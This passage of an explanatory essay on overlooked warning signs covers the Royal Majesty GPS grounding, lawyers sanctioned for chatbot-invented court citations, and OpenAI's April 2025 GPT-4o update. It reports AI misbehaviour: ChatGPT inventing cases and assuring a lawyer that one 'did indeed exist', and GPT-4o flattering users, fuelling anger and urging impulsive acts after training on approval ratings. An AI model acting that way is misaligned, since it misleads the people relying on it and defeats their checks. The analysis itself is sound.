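On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were some 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the trouble began with a loose cable.

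Within about an hour of departure, the cable had separated from the ship's GPS antenna. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without accounting for drift. Wind and sea pushed the ship slowly west, while the receiver kept reporting positions on the planned route and the autopilot steered by them.

The receiver chirped for one second when it switched. From then on its screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The letters were small, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' usual seat. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't used it.

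The officers still had to read that screen, because every hour they copied the position it showed onto a chart. All of them knew what the letters meant and had seen them before, yet all testified that they hadn't noticed them on this voyage. This is close to a natural test of whether people notice a warning sign when they aren't looking for one. The letters were on the same small screen as the numbers the officers needed, and three officers missed them over more than 30 hours.

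Earlier false alarms may have contributed. The letters had often appeared during brief losses of signal, which usually ended within minutes. A loud alarm normally sounded too, and the officers had come to depend on it. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions were calculated from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

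More signs appeared on the last evening. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, but it was probably another buoy that marked a wreck. Glare from the sunset kept him from identifying it by eye, and he thought the GPS made that unnecessary. The second officer, who took over at eight o'clock, never found the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the lanes, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did not act on them.

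The lookouts had noticed the signs, so attention wasn't the problem by then. The second officer reasoned in a circle, relying on the GPS position to dismiss a missing buoy that was evidence against that position. Each sign might have had an innocent explanation, but the missing buoy, unfamiliar lights and strange water together were enough to meet any reasonable condition for suspending trust.

Checking would have taken very little effort. A second receiver in the chart room, which used radio signals from land, showed the right position when someone consulted it after the grounding. The second officer had set his radar to a range of 6 miles. When the captain ran to the bridge and set another radar to 12 miles, he saw Nantucket at once, but too late. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3, and the NTSB estimated that the usual setting might have warned the crew up to 40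 minutes before the grounding.

The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at five and six o'clock and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the ship drifted at a steady rate, the gap would have been about 14 miles by five o'clock. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the receivers, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how often they check.

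The captain had ordered the hourly chart positions as a safeguard, but they came from the GPS and so repeated its error. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers might have concluded from this record that they no longer needed a second source. That explanation fits the laboratory research on complacency. The autopilot's own manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never seemed to fail.

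### Court decisions that never existed

The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed its fault on the screen, but an invented court decision, like the tribunal decisions in the property manager's legal note, may contain no sign of error that a reader could notice.

In the best-known early case, Mata v. Avianca, Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a document citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who wrote it, had thought the chatbot was a kind of "super search engine". Peter LoDuca, who signed it, had read it only for style and grammar because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm.

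When Schwartz wrote the filing, he had only excerpts and summaries from ChatGPT. He later said they seemed authentic because they included case names, detailed facts and the names of judges from the right courts. The longer texts that the lawyers gave the court in April were much less convincing. One, "Varghese", began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a different man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board. Another cited itself as a precedent. Castel held that LoDuca could have read the opening passages of "Varghese" and seen that it made no sense.

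Schwartz had a stronger warning sign than bad prose, because he had looked for the full text of "Varghese" and couldn't find it. He probably did this before the first filing, though his testimony leaves the date unclear. He explained the failure away: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that matters would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after the first challenge.

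The check was easy, because Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real and got the reply that the case did "indeed exist".

In Mata the other side raised the alarm, but opponents don't always do so. In 2025 a lawyer in California filed appeal briefs with 21 fake quotations after using several AI tools that, according to the Daily Journal, amplified one another's fabrications. The opposing lawyers had every reason to look for weaknesses in the briefs. Yet *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (Oncidi, 2025) reports that they did not alert the court to the fake citations and apparently learned of them from the court. The court therefore ordered the lawyer to pay the $10,000 sanction to its clerk instead of the other side.

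Some court filings contain visible signs of AI use. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which one brief had jumbled sentences, odd formatting and a leftover line in which a chatbot introduced its improved version of the text. A more careful user would have deleted that line, which would have made the brief look better but its citations no more real.

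### Why lawyers must check every citation

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal said that no filing should contain any citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified". In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Both rules require lawyers to search for errors before any sign of one appears, so being ready to doubt the chatbot is not enough.

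According to an article by AEI, a think tank, a federal appeals court explained in April 2026 that the duty comes from lawyers' obligations of competence and candour, whatever tools they use. It therefore doesn't depend on AI being especially unreliable, and it also applies to specialist products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that look up documents before answering.

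Weighing the effort of a check against the loss from a missed error, as with lease summaries, suggests another reason for the duty to check citations. Much of the loss from a fake citation falls on people other than the lawyer who saved the time, so a lawyer who counted only personal losses would check too little. Castel's list of harms includes the opponent's wasted money, the court's lost time, the client's lost chance to use real precedents, and damage to the reputations of judges named as authors of decisions they never wrote. The duty also saves repeated work, because a judge who can rely on the lawyer's signature has less need to look up every case again.

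A quick search for a citation exposes invented cases, but not misdescriptions of real cases or false quotations. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53 per cent of them, misdescriptions of real cases 26 per cent, and false quotations attributed to judges 20 per cent.

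Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief in New York's Flycatcher case did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations personally. After further false citations, the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client in February 2026, and in October awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer. If it takes 2 minutes to look up each case and 15 minutes to read the relevant part, looking up all 60 takes two hours and reading them takes 15 hours. That is a lot of time, even though lawyers who do their own research have to do much of this reading anyway. But looking up just ten of the cases at random would have had about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one fake.

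The number of known cases has grown quickly. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-generated falsehoods. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that month (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

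In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, observed that the problem had grown despite news stories, training sessions and pleas from judges, and that it "shows no sign of abating". LawDistrict found that people without a lawyer were involved in 60 per cent of the US cases, and many of these people may never have heard the warnings.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

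On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. They noticed a fault without looking for that specific one. But their job was to examine the model, so their success is weak evidence that users who have stopped questioning it would notice a fault too.

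OpenAI weighed this unease against automated tests that generally looked good and an A/B test in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. The company went ahead because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

Neither result was good evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. The release process didn't test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. And people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. The A/B test therefore partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval, which was what had made it sycophantic.

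Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule its testers on the strength of automated evaluations and A/B tests. That is plausible, but testers' vague unease can also be a false alarm. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Their unease would then raise the chance of a fault from 10 to about 31 per cent. A favourable A/B test should hardly lower that figure if the suspected fault is one that users enjoy. A 31 per cent chance would easily justify a few more days of testing, though it might not justify abandoning the update. Testers could, for example, ask the model to judge the same business plan twice, presented once as the user's own and once as a rival's. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders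 can't replace these invented figures with real ones.

Users noticed the fault within days and, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also mentions internal signals, so complaints were not the only reason for the withdrawal, but its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanked everyone who had spoken up.

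According to that statement, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If only one in 10,000 had complained, the company would have received 50,000 reports. A fault that affects everyone can therefore be discovered quickly, even if most users overlook it or like it, as long as someone collects the complaints. A property manager can't rely on this, because a misread clause in one lease may affect only one tenant.

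### Different failures, different remedies

The table compares the main sign in each case with the check that could have settled the matter. The times are rough estimates.

| Case | Main sign | Who could notice it without a search | Check available | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Small letters on the GPS screen | Officers copying the position | Reading the second receiver | A minute or so |
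| Invented citations | Often none in the text | Often nobody | Looking up and reading each case | Minutes per case |
| GPT-4o update | A feeling that something was off | Testers talking to the model | A test for sycophancy | Probably a delayed release |

Designers can make a quiet warning sign harder to miss. The NTSB recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone switches them off, and automatic comparison of positions from independent receivers. With such an alarm, the officers would have learned of the fault soon after leaving Bermuda without having to watch for it.

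A more prominent warning can't help a lawyer whose chatbot has no record of having invented a case. Somebody has to look the case up, and a fixed rule to do so is more dependable than waiting for suspicion. The rule can be narrow enough that the lawyer looks up every case the chatbot names without questioning each line of argument it suggests.

OpenAI's testers had already noticed something, so the company needed to change how it decided whether to release an update. It has promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. This gives weak but relevant evidence more weight against strong evidence about something else. It will also delay some sound updates.

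In all three cases, people took comfort from checks that shared the fault they were meant to catch. The ship's alarm compared two estimates based on the same data, Schwartz asked ChatGPT about ChatGPT's own invention, and OpenAI asked users whether they liked a model trained partly on what users liked. Such a check can be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to dismiss the next warning sign.

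### How hindsight distorts the record

Anyone who knows that the Royal Majesty ran aground will read the red lights as a warning. The second officer saw them on a calm, clear night, while his screen showed the ship on course. An accident report also gathers the important signs into a few pages, whereas the crew encountered them over several hours, amid everything else on the watch.

Nearly two hours before the Royal Majesty grounded, someone on a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave a position very close to the Royal Majesty's true one. The NTSB found it reasonable that the second officer did not respond. The position was about 17 miles from where he believed he was, the call conveyed no urgency, and the fishermen were otherwise speaking Portuguese. But the NTSB blamed him for ignoring his failure to sight a buoy, because the ship's instructions already required officers to call the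 captain if they did not sight a navigation mark on time.

That suggests a fair test for missed signs is whether a rule or practice that people already knew called for a check. Schwartz and LoDuca fail this test, since Rule 11 was decades old. OpenAI's decision is harder to judge because the company had no rule that testers' unease should stop a release, and it said it should have paid closer attention only after users had shown that the testers were right.

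It also matters how often the same sign appears when nothing is wrong, as Levy argued about the invented anthropology professor. The letters on the ship's GPS screen had appeared many times without harm. Case reports rarely include such occasions, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

Case reports also can't show how often people catch faults, because faults caught early leave few records. If a lawyer looks up an invented case and deletes it before filing, no court rules on it. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track all fake citations. Its growth may reflect more use of AI, less checking by lawyers or more checking by courts. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because few cases from 2023 and 2024 have since come to light. But judges who now check new filings have little reason to recheck old ones.

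In Mata, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, then noticed the mistake and promptly corrected it. Castel mentioned this in a footnote to his ruling as an example of the mischief that fake cases can cause. If the lawyers had noticed the mistake before filing the brief, it would not have appeared in the ruling.
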